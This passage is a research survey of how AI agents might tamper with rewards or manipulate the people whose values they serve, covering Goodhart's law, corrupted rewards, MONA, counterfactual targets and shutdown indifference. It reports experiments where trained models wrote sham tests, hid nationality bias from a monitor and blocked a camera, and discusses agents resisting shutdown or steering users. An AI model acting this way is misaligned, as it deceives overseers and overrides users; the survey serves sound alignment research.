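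The definition of uninfluenceable learning fails for the same reason. Suppose Ann would want paving if steered and a garden if left alone. Both facts belong to a single environment, since an environment covers everything that would happen in response to any action. Her final preference depends on the agent's policy, so the environment alone doesn't determine the correct reward function, just as it didn't for the child whose parents disagreed.

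Designers can restore the condition by fixing which version of Ann's values the agent serves. It could serve what she wanted when it started work or, with a counterfactual reward function, what she would have wanted if nobody had switched it on. The agent then gains nothing by steering her. But an agent that serves the wishes she had at the start will also ignore every later change of mind, even one it had no part in. If Ann asked for paving in spring and came to love gardening over the summer, the agent would still lay the paving.

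If Ann can correct the agent whenever she changes her mind, the agent may be able to influence her corrections. Armstrong and colleagues warn that, for this reason, a learning process which humans can modify while it is running "will almost certainly be riggable". To avoid this, designers would have to define a great deal rigorously in advance. Even in the example of the child asking a parent, they would need to define "asking" and "parent".

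## Can feedback teach an agent to leave the source of feedback alone?

Demski doubts that people can train an agent not to manipulate as long as they give feedback only on what it does. Designers who can't define manipulation in advance might try this, giving negative feedback whenever the agent tampers with its reward or steers a person, in the hope that it learns to stop. Demski's argument builds on Goodhart's law, which links wireheading and manipulation to more ordinary failures of measurement.

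### Four ways for a measure to fail

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control something. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind this breakdown, using G for the goal and M for the measure that stands in for it.

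The simplest mechanism is regressional Goodhart, in which the measurement M equals the true value G plus noise. Choosing the options with the highest M partly selects for noise that happens to be high. If G and the noise are both normally distributed around zero with the same spread, an option that measures 10 is worth only 5 on average. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of picking basketball players by height alone. They consider this the easiest variant to beat, because Bayes' rule can be used to calculate how far to discount the measurement.

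In extremal Goodhart, optimisation pushes the world into unusual conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal as it did before. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its highest readings are a less reliable guide to storm damage.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention breaks the link between a measure and the goal it stands for. Someone who uses wind-speed data to choose a site and then fills it with windmills may alter the wind enough to make the data useless. One form is metric manipulation, as when a teacher raises test scores without the students learning any more.

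Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different goals. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras for the reward.

Wireheading is a form of adversarial Goodhart in which the agent manipulates the metric. An AIXI agent that seizes its reward button sets the measure directly, like a teacher who changes students' test scores. But the programmers chose the measure and the agent exploits it, so the agent is more like the people who bred cobras to collect a bounty on them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) also uses "adversarial" for cases where an agent manipulates the proxy.

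Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme fits less neatly when the agent changes a person. They treat the goal G as a fixed function that gives each state of the world a number, so nothing the agent does can change it. That works for the face-value agent in Ann's yard, whose leading questions manipulate what she says, which is a measure. The final-wishes agent changes what she wants, and nothing has collapsed by the standard of her final wishes. To call this a failure, we have to treat what Ann wants afterwards as itself a proxy for something else, such as what she would have wanted if nobody had steered her.

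The harm from over-optimisation depends partly on how large the errors can get. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure M as the goal G plus an error, and analyses different kinds of error. With normally distributed errors, Goodhart's law holds only in a very weak form. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, M and G are negatively correlated among the highest values of M, so pushing M higher makes things worse. An agent that can set M directly is probably closer to the power-law case, because a worthless outcome can then get the highest score.

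### Worlds that look good

If designers replace the reward signal with a person who judges the outcomes, that person's judgement is still a measure. Suppose a malicious system designs possible futures and shows them to a judge, who approves the most attractive one. The system could design a siren world, which looks irresistible but hides terrible suffering where the judge will never look.

A system could choose a siren world without being malicious. These futures, which impress the judge but hide something terrible, are possible whoever does the searching, so an unrestricted search for the future that most impresses the judge could find one. Even if the chosen future hides nothing terrible, it was selected for how good it looks to the judge, which may not match how good the lives in it are.

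*The Pointers Problem* concludes that even a perfect model of human judgement would not be enough, because people may care about parts of a universe that they can't examine. Armstrong has hypothesised that every bad future has a flaw that someone could explain to the judge, who would then reject that future. If so, the danger would be smaller, and debates that bring out objections could protect the judge.

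A less thorough search would also help. A designer who chose at random among futures the judge finds acceptable would probably miss the siren worlds, because they are rare. But the fewer futures the designer examines, the less likely any of them is to be very good.

### What feedback cannot rule out

Demski thinks the general failure behind these cases is identifying the process that produces feedback "too literally" with what the feedback is meant to teach. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about its goal, the intended one, "build bridges", and a rival, "do whatever this process rewards". The rival fits all of the feedback because the process produced it, while the intended hypothesis fits only if the people giving feedback make no mistakes. Feedback on outputs therefore can't count against the rival without counting at least as much against the intended goal.

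Punishing the agent for tampering does not change this. If people punish it every time they catch it tampering with the reward button, the rival hypothesis fits those punishments too, and implies that the agent should take control of the button when nobody will notice.

The argument assumes that the agent can model the feedback process well, since feedback can correct a poor model. It is also about which hypotheses the evidence can rule out, but the alignment researcher Alex Turner has objected that training does not work by testing an agent's hypotheses about reward.

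### Three ways to teach bridge-building

Demski's earlier essay, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, shows how the failure returns after it seems to be fixed. In its scenario, designers want to teach a system to build bridges by showing it examples.

They begin with a classifier that sorts camera footage into successful bridge-building and everything else. An agent that tries to satisfy this classifier has a reason to play a film of bridge-building in front of its own camera. The designers can respond with a negative example, in which someone puts a television in front of the camera and the footage afterwards looks like a real success. This helps because the hypothesis "the camera shows a bridge going up" gives the wrong answer for that example. But nobody can think of every such trick in advance, and the rest of the system may keep learning while the classifier stays fixed. (Whether designers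 should rely on patches of this kind is a wider question.)

The designers therefore score the agent's model of the physical world instead of its footage, as Hibbard proposed. One part of the system learns the model and tries only to predict well, and a classifier learns which situations in that model count as bridge-building. If the agent thinks of a new way to fool its camera, the classifier should reject the plan because it involves no physical bridge. If the agent later revises its model, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples.

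The flaw is that the people who label the examples are also part of the physical world. "Bridge-building" could therefore mean the situations that people recorded and labelled as bridge-building when they trained this system. The table compares this hypothesis with the intended one.

| Example | Label | "A bridge is built" | "People label it bridge-building" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A crew builds a bridge | yes | yes | yes |
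| A screen shows a film of a bridge | no | no | no |
| A fake bridge fools the labeller | yes | no | yes |

A negative example worked against the film trick because people could label a real bridge and a picture of one differently. To refute the labelling hypothesis, they would need an example that they both labelled and did not label as bridge-building. No such example can exist, so adding more examples or choosing them more carefully won't help.

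Demski's third design has people evaluate the hypotheses themselves, for example by answering questions about imaginary worlds. Suppose a crew builds a bridge in a world where nobody is labelling anything. People will say this counts, while the labelling hypothesis implies that it doesn't, so their answer finally separates the two hypotheses. Demski was not sure exactly how such a system should work, and it would have to explain its learned models in terms people understand. A subtler rival hypothesis could also survive, namely "whatever people say when asked about an imaginary case".

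### Rewards that may be false

The bridge example suggests that the way an agent gets its feedback matters as much as the amount, and Demski notes a similar point in a mathematical study. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, give every state s of the world a true reward Ṙ(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)),

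where Cₛ is a corruption function that can differ from state to state. In one of their examples, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In that state, Cₛ turns every true reward into 1. They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knew its environment from the start.

If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent can do well in all cases. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image, in which the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function is Cₛ⁻(x) = Cₛ(1 − x). The two environments show the agent identical rewards, because

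Cₛ⁻(1 − Ṙ(s)) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s)).

The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves the same way in both, and its true rewards over t steps in the two environments add up to t. Over 10 steps, an agent that earns 8 in one environment earns 2 in the other. Any agent's worst-case regret is therefore at least half that of the worst possible agent. The robot, for instance, can't know whether the shower's reward is false and baking cakes is worthwhile, or the reverse.

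Limiting the corruption is not enough to prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues allow as few as two corrupt states, make high rewards common, and let the agent reach any state and stay there. They compare an agent that seeks observed reward with one that uses observed reward only as evidence of true reward. In the worst case, both do almost as badly as possible. If 100 states are open to corruption, each agent can lose 0.99 reward per step in the long run. The second agent has the right aim, but all its evidence about a state comes from that state, so nothing contradicts a corrupt state that reports a high reward.

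### Asking from somewhere else

The remedy is what Everitt and colleagues call decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about a state while it is in a different one. Suppose the robot can be in the kitchen or the shower, each place has a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts what the robot observes there. If an ordinary RL robot sees 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower, it can rule out only a kitchen worth 1 and a shower worth 0, because both observations would then be false. With decoupled feedback, the robot can learn about both places from either one. If it gets the same report in both, 0 for the kitchen and 1 for the shower, the report must be true, because otherwise both places would be corrupt.

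More generally, an agent can learn the true reward of a state if it can observe that reward from a place known to be safe, or from more than 2q places when at most q are corrupt. If at most one place is corrupt, three are enough. For example, if the robot observes a reward of 1 for showering from the shower but 0 from both the kitchen and the hall, it can go with the majority and conclude that the true reward is 0.

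Some kinds of feedback meet this condition more easily than others. Stories can describe almost any situation, and an agent can hear them almost anywhere. A supervisor can also evaluate situations in a laboratory where the designers have checked the sensors. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human's action in a state mostly gives the robot information about states it could soon reach. Everitt and colleagues construct a case in which the robot always misperceives the human's action in one state, concludes that the human likes that state, and stays there. Such a case is harder to construct for this robot than for an ordinary RL agent, so the robot may be less vulnerable.

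When decoupled feedback is unavailable, an agent can limit the damage by optimising less hard. A quantilising agent picks at random from the states with high observed reward instead of going to the one with the highest. If at most 0.1 per cent of states are corrupt and high rewards are common, its long-run regret is at most about 0.06 per step. This has the same appeal as choosing at random among acceptable futures to avoid a siren world.

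Both remedies require most states to be uncorrupted, which is more plausible when the source of error is a faulty sensor than when it is a mistaken person. If the robot's owner has a false belief about showers, the robot will get the same wrong feedback in every room, so most of the feedback will support the error. Everitt and colleagues accept that human errors probably require different assumptions.

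Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, supply some. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched it on video sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If designers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can conclude that she values grasping, and they can reward that from then on. Lang and Forré model her feedback on an observation o as

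Σ (how strongly she believes feature ω is present in o) × (how much she values ω), summed over all features ω.

Even a perfect account of her beliefs may leave her values uncertain. For example, if she believes that every successful grasp is also gentle, we can't tell from her feedback which of the two she cares about. The ambiguity disappears if her beliefs about different observations vary enough to cover every combination of features that could occur. Lang and Forré don't expect designers to know a person's beliefs exactly, so they prove that a less exact model can be good enough, and suggest building one from a large pretrained AI model.

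Neither of these papers lets the agent change what people value. One fixes the true reward function, and the other fixes the evaluator's values. If the agent had steered Ann into wanting paving, she would tell it so in every room, and she would have no false belief for it to correct.

### Feedback on how the agent thinks

In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski proposes that the agent treat all feedback as a proxy for values, with none of it a gold standard, and that people give feedback on the agent's thinking as well as its actions. They could tell it that manipulation rests on a wrong interpretation of its goal. The hypothesis "the goal is whatever people label as good" would then count as mistaken even though it predicts the labels best. Demski compares this to Eliezer Yudkowsky's approach in *Creating Friendly AI* (2001), but doesn't think that document contains enough to make the idea work.

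Demski calls the wider project "learning normativity", where normativity is roughly what people mean by "should". His example is language. No set of rules or texts fully defines correct English, and every speaker makes mistakes, yet children learn to tell mistakes from correct usage.

His essay *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity* sets out what an artificial learner would need in order to do something similar. People should be able to say how sure they are of their feedback, and the agent should be able to reinterpret it later. For example, if it finds out that Ann agrees to anything when she is tired, it should reconsider what it learned from her earlier answers. Its method of interpreting feedback may also be wrong, and so may its method of improving that method. If designers make any of these unchangeable, they give the agent another imperfect measure to optimise. Demski therefore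 wants the agent to learn at every level. Because people can comment on only a few levels, he also wants it to apply what it learns at one level to others.

Feedback on an agent's thinking also has to generalise to similar mistakes, and ordinary Bayesian learning does not ensure that it will. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.2 to the intended goal, 0.4 to "whatever people label as good", and 0.4 to "whatever people label as good on weekdays". People reject the second hypothesis, so the agent removes it and rescales the others to add up to 1. The intended goal rises to 0.33, but the weekday hypothesis, which contains the same mistake, rises to 0.67. People would have to find and reject every variant separately.

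The agent could instead have a second level of hypotheses about which first-level hypotheses are bad. These would generalise from people's verdicts, but nobody would give feedback on the second level itself, so it could contain the original error in a new form, such as "a good hypothesis is whatever people approve of". Demski therefore asks for feedback that applies to every part of the process.

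Demski has not worked out how to do this. Hypotheses would have to include claims about how to evaluate hypotheses, so the agent's confidence in a hypothesis could depend on that same confidence. A new observation would change some probabilities directly, and those changes would then alter others, apparently in violation of Bayes' rule. "How all of this should work seems quite unclear", he wrote. He has sketched a system that accepts feedback at every level, but it makes a permanent update as each piece arrives, so it can't properly reinterpret old feedback.

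People would also need to understand an agent's thoughts before they could correct them. Demski treats this as a separate difficulty and tries to design the system we would want if we had perfect tools for inspecting thoughts. Even with such tools, the agent might be able to influence the people who judge its thoughts.

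## Can the target be put out of the agent's reach?

Designers could have an agent serve a version of Ann's values that it can't change, instead of teaching it to leave her values alone. Everitt and colleagues describe two ways to keep a quantity off the path from an agent's actions to its reward. The agent can judge its plans by the current version of the quantity, which is already settled when it starts to plan, or by a hidden version that its actions never affect. The goal may keep changing under the first method, and it is harder to specify and compute under the second.

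If the target is a person's values, the four main candidates are the values Ann had when she switched the agent on, the values she has now, the values she would have had without the agent's influence, and the values she would have if she could think better.

### Ann at the start

The simplest choice is for the agent to serve the wishes Ann had when she switched it on, or a moment earlier to leave a margin for error. Nothing the agent does later can change those wishes, and its goal stays fixed.

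The drawback is that Ann can't easily correct the agent, and it might even work against her. Suppose she asked for paving in spring, but by autumn she wants a garden and will cancel the paving unless the agent steers her back, which carries a penalty of 1. Leaving her alone scores 0 by her spring wishes, because the yard stays unpaved, while steering her scores 10 − 1 = 9. The agent might also stop her from switching it off, for the same reason.

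So the agent can still manipulate Ann, even though it can't manipulate its target. *The Pointers Problem* adds that a correctly working system will manipulate her only when her earlier self would endorse it. In this example, the agent would leave her alone if the Ann of spring counted being steered as a loss of more than 9 points.

### Ann now

The agent could instead always help Ann as she is at this moment. Demski suggests using a very slightly earlier Ann, such as the one whose light is just reaching the agent, so that no present action can affect her. This agent gains nothing by showing Ann muddy lawns to make her want paving, because it scores the plan by the wishes she had before she saw the lawns. It would manipulate her only if her present wishes favoured manipulation, or if it had misread those wishes.

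Whenever Ann changes her mind, the agent's goal changes too, so it may plant something on Monday and dig it up on Friday. Demski thinks this may be the best we can do. The agent is only as inconsistent as Ann is, and nobody can be fully aligned with a person whose own goals are inconsistent.

A further difficulty arises if the agent plans ahead and foresees its own changes of goal. Suppose Ann wants a garden now, but the agent predicts that she will visit a neighbour's new patio, come home wanting paving, and have it dig the garden up. That would be a loss by her present wishes, so the agent has a reason to keep her away from the neighbour. Although it gains nothing by making Ann easier to please, it does gain by preventing her wishes from changing, as did the agent that walked around the user to go on gathering rocks.

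An agent that doesn't plan for later outcomes has no such reason. In 2014, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed an agent of this kind, called the approval-directed agent. It chooses each action by how highly a person would rate it, rather than planning to maximise the approval it will collect over time.

*Stable Pointers to Value II* compares this with the solution to the easy problem. An observation-utility agent judges its plans by its present utility function, and an approval-directed agent judges them by the person's present approval. An agent that maximised Ann's eventual approval might show her the pictures of muddy lawns, since she would be delighted with the paving afterwards. An approval-directed agent considers whether Ann, who hasn't yet seen the pictures, would object to being shown them to stop her wanting a garden. If she would, it doesn't show them.

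Ann can't judge every plan herself. Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, gives two reasons in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). A person considers several plans a second in daily life, so an AI that did a useful amount of work would probably need billions or trillions of evaluations. The plans would also use a world model that people can't read. The agent would therefore need a learned substitute for Ann, and its judgments might differ from hers.

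Ann's knowledge would also limit the agent. If the agent considered a new technique in nanotechnology, neither Ann nor an accurate imitation of her could tell whether the idea was good. If she judged the agent by results instead, she could at least look at what it produced.

Byrnes thinks human pride shows the arrangement is possible. In his example, Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. Alex could win Hugh's approval by tricking him into thinking Alex is honest. But while Alex is still considering the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so the plan seems bad to him. Byrnes accepts that Alex might go ahead if other motives outweighed this one, and he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design. One reader objected that imagined approval might drift away from what is good, with no feedback to correct it.

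### Approval in training

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Leaving out discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose the action at step i that maximises

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + … + r(s_T, a_T),

where s is the state, a is the action and T is the last step. MONA trains it to maximise only

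rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only if the overseer can see why those actions would help.

In Farquhar and colleagues' causal influence diagram, paths run from an ordinary agent's present action through every later state to every later reward, so the agent may have a reason to prepare a deception now and benefit from it ten steps later. A MONA agent's only paths run through the present state to the two rewards for the present step. The agent can still gain by misleading whoever supplies rᴬ, for instance by making a harmful action look helpful.

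They ran three experiments that compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning, and gave both methods the same feedback. In one, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much they covered. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was cheating. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent simply sorted the list. It earned less reward in training but did better on tests the researchers had held back. (They had told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that it would have something to learn, which may have affected the results.)

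In another experiment, the same model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accepted or rejected each applicant from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The agent received +1 for the rewarded decision and −1 for the other, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent scored about 0.4. The ordinary agent scored more because it had learned to describe the same finances more gloomily for English applicants than for Welsh ones. A monitor that penalised mentions of nationality found almost none. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not.

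The last experiment used a small grid where the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game as soon as it detected a box going in. The agent was meant to push in one box, but it could block the camera with one box and then push in both. Agents trained to look many steps ahead blocked the camera and pushed in both, while the MONA agent didn't. MONA training also stopped an agent that already blocked the camera from doing so, which shows that the method does more than keep an agent from discovering the trick.

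Its success depends on where the approval comes from. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from the agent's summary, and used the result of that decision as approval. The copy did not learn, so the agent couldn't coordinate with its later self. Instead, the agent learned to write summaries whose tone led the copy to use nationality. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer beforehand, not on what happens when someone carries it out. So Ann has to judge the muddy lawns before they affect her.

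In the grid experiment, the approval came from a policy that was already known to behave well. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) tries learned approval instead. One model estimates the probability that an action belongs to the intended behaviour, another estimates the probability that it belongs to a hack, and the approval is the first probability minus the second. The second model needs examples of hacking to learn from, but MONA was meant to help even when nobody can recognise a hack.

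MONA gives up good strategies that the overseer can't understand, such as AlphaGo's move 37, which top Go players at first took for a blunder. It also doesn't protect against manipulation that takes only one step. If a single flattering message wins Ann's approval, a MONA agent has an incentive to send it. Designers can make the steps smaller, but to choose a safe size they would have to know how much an agent can do to a person in one step.

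### Ann without the agent

A third option is to ask what Ann would have wanted if the agent had never influenced her. Everitt and colleagues make this precise with a counterfactual reward function. The designers choose a fixed policy, πˢᵃᶠᵉ, that should have little effect on the person. The agent then tries to maximise

Σ R(Sₜ; Θ̃ₜ), summed over the remaining time steps,

where Sₜ is the actual state of the world and Θ̃ₜ stands for the settings the reward function would have had at time t if the agent had followed πˢᵃᶠᵉ from the beginning. The agent's real actions change Sₜ but not Θ̃ₜ.

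In the game with rocks and diamonds, πˢᵃᶠᵉ could be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can work out that its settings would have rewarded diamonds if it had followed πˢᵃᶠᵉ. So it gathers diamonds, whatever its current settings are. If Everitt and colleagues' three assumptions about the reward function hold, the only instrumental goal the agent can have for its actual settings is to make them more informative about the settings it would have had under πˢᵃᶠᵉ.

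This target can reflect changes in Ann's values. If she would have come to love gardening over the summer without any help from the agent, the agent plants a garden. Direct learning required designers to specify what each of her answers is evidence for. With this target, the agent can instead learn from experience how people come to update its settings, provided the process works the same way in the real world and the imagined one.

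But the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose πˢᵃᶠᵉ is to stay switched off, and Ann first realises how much she dislikes paving when she sees the agent lay the first few slabs. She tells it to stop, but it carries on, because if it had stayed off there would have been no slabs for her to complain about. As a safeguard for such cases, Everitt and colleagues suggest that the agent plan as if its method of learning would never change, which removes any motive to protect that method. The user could then replace the method with one that follows the current settings.

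The choice of πˢᵃᶠᵉ also matters. If it includes asking Ann a leading question, the agent will faithfully serve a version of Ann influenced by that question. If it involves no contact at all, the target may come to differ greatly from the real Ann. After ten years, the agent would be serving a version of her who had never lived with it, and it would be relying on its own model of what she was like.

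### Ann at her best

Designers could also have the agent serve Ann's idealised values, meaning what she would want after better thinking. The best-known version, Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), defines the target as what people would want if they were somewhat smarter, knew somewhat more, and had grown up together for longer.

Another version is HCH, which stands for "humans consulting HCH". Suppose Ann has to decide what to do with her yard and can pass questions to copies of herself. One copy works out which plants grow in shade, another compares costs, and each can consult further copies. HCH is the answer the first Ann would give with all this help. In a variation that Demski mentions, designers train the agent to do at each moment what HCH would tell it, so the imagined people also do the planning.

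These targets are meant to deal with bad judgement as well as manipulation. Ann might approve a yard that floods every winter because nobody told her about the drains, but a better-informed Ann would not. This ideal Ann is imaginary, so the agent can't manipulate her by showing her pictures of muddy lawns.

The disadvantage is that nobody can ask the ideal Ann anything, so a proposal of this kind needs a practical method as well as an abstract definition. HCH has such a method, a training procedure called iterated amplification, but the agent would still only approximate the answer. An agent confident in its estimate might also overrule the real Ann, because it would treat her protests only as evidence about what the ideal Ann wants.

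The table shows how the four targets differ when Ann used to want paving and now wants a garden.

| Target | She changed her mind by herself | The agent's honest sketches convinced her | The agent steered her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann at the start | paving | paving | paving |
| Ann now | garden | garden | garden |
| Ann if the agent had stayed off | garden | paving | paving |
| Ann at her best | whatever she would ideally want | whatever she would ideally want | whatever she would ideally want |

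Most people would probably want the agent to plant a garden in the first two cases but not to profit from the third. None of the targets guarantees that result. The counterfactual target comes closest, but it doesn't distinguish between the agent changing someone's mind by informing them and by manipulating them.

### Time travel

Each target discussed so far seems to be safe from manipulation by the agent, though it may have other faults. Demski arrived at the very hard problem by noticing that this safety depends on assumptions about the world.

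The target of serving Ann as she is now is out of the agent's reach only if actions can't affect the past. Suppose the agent finds a way to travel through time. It can plant the garden Ann wants, which is worth 6, or go back and bring her up to want nothing but an empty yard, which takes no further work and is worth 10. If it follows the second plan, "Ann as she was a second ago" refers to someone who wants an empty yard. An agent that predicts the whole history resulting from each plan, and then looks up Ann's wishes in that history, will prefer to travel back.

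Demski sees no reason to expect, from the basic design, that an agent so nearly aligned would notice the flaw and try to correct it. By the agent's own measure the flaw is an opportunity, and the agent might devote considerable resources to time travel.

In a comment on *The Pointers Problem*, a reader replied that the agent could do the calculation in a different order. It would keep a model of the present state of the world and a separate set of rules for how the world changes. It would read Ann's wishes from the present state before considering any action, and apply the rules only to predict what each action leads to. The wishes that score the plans are then fixed in advance. Bringing up a different Ann produces no garden, so by those wishes it scores 0. (This is the same remedy that the easy problem needed, when the agent judged its plans by Θₖ instead of Θₜ.)

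The commenter pointed out a drawback of this design, which is that it avoids the problem by committing the agent to a view of time that might be wrong. The agent's model assumes one present state, which the rules carry forward into the future. If time travel is possible, it is unclear what such a model should predict. People get into the same difficulty when they say that smallpox was eradicated sooner "after" someone travelled back in time, as though the past had changed at a particular moment.

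### The agent in the ideal society

The agent can read Ann's wishes from the present state only if that state contains them. The verdict of an ideal society isn't part of any present state, so the agent has to work it out.

Demski imagines an agent that serves CEV. It can't simulate a whole ideal society, so it reasons about what such a society would decide, and discovers that the society would contain an exact copy of the agent. The people there have realised that they are a thought experiment set up to make decisions about the real world. To understand what they are deciding, they have built a simulation of the real world, which includes the agent. In this scenario, the copy could also break out of the simulation and take control of the society's decisions.

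Suppose the society, left alone, would set a demanding goal on which the agent expects to score 0.4 out of 1. If the copy took over, it could have the society set a trivial one, on which the agent would score 1. An exact copy in the same situation makes the same choice as the original, so if the agent adopts the rule "whenever I find that I can control the ideal society, I do", it can expect to score 1 instead of 0.4.

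This influence, called logical control, is unusual because the agent sends no signal to the society, which doesn't exist. Two identical calculators show the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. In the same way, when the agent settles how it decides, it also settles what the copy does, and therefore what CEV is.

The hard problem arises because an agent can have a complete definition of its utility function without knowing the function's outputs, just as anyone can define the trillionth digit of π without knowing which digit it is. An observation-utility agent is safe from the easy problem because it runs its utility function on each plan. If the function is too hard to run, the agent has to estimate the result, and the estimate may depend on the agent's own decisions. The easy problem then turns into the hard one, even though neither the definition nor anyone's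 mind has changed.

HCH can have the same problem. If the copies of Ann reason about the agent in enough detail, perhaps to predict how it would carry out their advice, its decisions can influence what they advise. Even a target in the past may not be entirely safe. Suppose Ann studied the agent's program before switching it on, predicted that it would make a mess of any garden, and settled for paving. The way the agent makes decisions would then have shaped her wish, even though none of its actions could have.

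Designers could rule these cases out one at a time by stipulating that the ideal society never learns that it is imaginary, never builds a copy of the agent, or can always contain the copy. But the agent's safety would then depend on what imaginary people do, and a society that isn't allowed to study the agent may give it worse instructions. The agent could also ignore its influence on the verdict when it plans, which resembles causal decision theory.

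Even if time travel and escaped copies never occur, they show a problem with defining an aligned agent as one that serves a target it can't reach. Under that definition, an agent could stop being aligned because of a discovery in physics, without any change in the agent itself. The agent would also have had a motive to reach the target all along, so it might do so as soon as it found a way.

The exceptions can also be ordinary. In the loan experiment, the frozen model was supposed to be a judge that the agent couldn't coordinate with, but the agent learned to steer it through the tone of a summary.

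## Can an agent plan as if it had no influence on the target?

Designers could also let the agent influence the target but have it plan as if it couldn't. In *The Pointers Problem*, Demski calls a proposal of this kind probably the best thing he has seen. The agent deletes the manipulative pathways from its model of the world (the causal routes by which its actions would change the target by manipulating the person), then picks the action that does best in the edited model. Demski thinks the idea came from Armstrong but isn't certain.

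The final-wishes agent steers Ann because its model includes the effect of muddy-lawn pictures on what she wants. Let w be what Ann ends up wanting, and U(a, w) the score of plan a if she wants w. An ordinary planner maximises

Σ P(w | a) × U(a, w), summed over all w,

whereas an agent that has deleted the pathway maximises

Σ P(w) × U(a, w), summed over all w.

In the first sum, steering raises the probability that Ann wants paving to 1, so it scores 9, as before. In the second, that probability stays at 0.5 whatever the agent does, and steering scores 4. Asking still scores 8, because it reveals what Ann wants without changing it, so the agent asks.

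This agent gets the same numbers as the original-wishes agent, but it serves Ann as she will be when the work is done, rather than a past version of her. If she is likely to take up gardening over the summer without any help, P(w) can reflect that. The agent may be able to manipulate her and know exactly how to do it, but it does not count the result as a benefit when it plans.

Armstrong gave a general formula of this type in *A brief note on factoring out certain variables* (2016). He also noted that if what Ann wants depends on what the agent does, P(w) has no value until someone specifies how likely the agent is to take each action. He conceded that there may be no natural way to choose these probabilities.

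### Indifference to a shutdown button

The idea grew out of work on switching agents off. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person holding a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. A very capable AI would take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong wanted to make the AI indifferent to being destroyed, so that it would have no reason to interfere.

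*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes a version of the problem with a shutdown button. The agent acts, the programmers press the button or don't, and the agent acts again. It has one utility function for normal operation, Uₙ, and another that rewards shutting down, Uₛ. If shutting down is worth less to the agent than carrying on, it has a reason to stop the programmers from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth more, it has a reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by doing something alarming.

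The remedy is to pay the agent the difference. If someone presses the button, the agent receives Uₛ + f(a), where a is its first action and

f(a) = E[Uₙ | not pressed; a] − E[Uₛ | pressed; a].

For example, if carrying on is worth 10 and shutting down is worth 2, the agent receives an extra 8 in utility when someone presses the button, so it expects 10 either way. It therefore won't give up anything to change the chance that someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it chooses its first action as if it cared only about Uₙ and believed that nobody would ever press the button.

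An agent that plans as if its shutdown button will stay unpressed won't prepare for a shutdown, even when it should. Suppose it is writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site, and could make the machines halt safely when someone presses the button. It won't accept even a tiny inconvenience to do this. An agent that plans as if it can't influence Ann will be equally careless about influencing her by accident.

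Soares and colleagues also found that the agent may try to "manage the news". In their example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. If the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so E[Uₙ | not pressed] is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though it has no effect on the coin. A reader of Armstrong's 2016 note pointed out that his formula has the same flaw, since an agent could enter a lottery and arrange for someone to press the button if it loses.

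### The link to causal decision theory

Soares and colleagues compare this mistake to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome. Causal decision theory instead recommends the action with the best effects. The arm is good news, because an unpressed button now means heads, but it doesn't affect the coin toss. They suggest that the agent might do better to reason about what would happen if the button were unpressed, rather than what it could infer from an unpressed button.

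Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalised an idea of Chris Olah's that works this way. In its calculation, the agent sets the button's state directly, without changing what causes it. In the coin example, setting the button to "unpressed" gives the agent no information about the coin. The coin is still equally likely to land either way, so the agent gains nothing from the arm.

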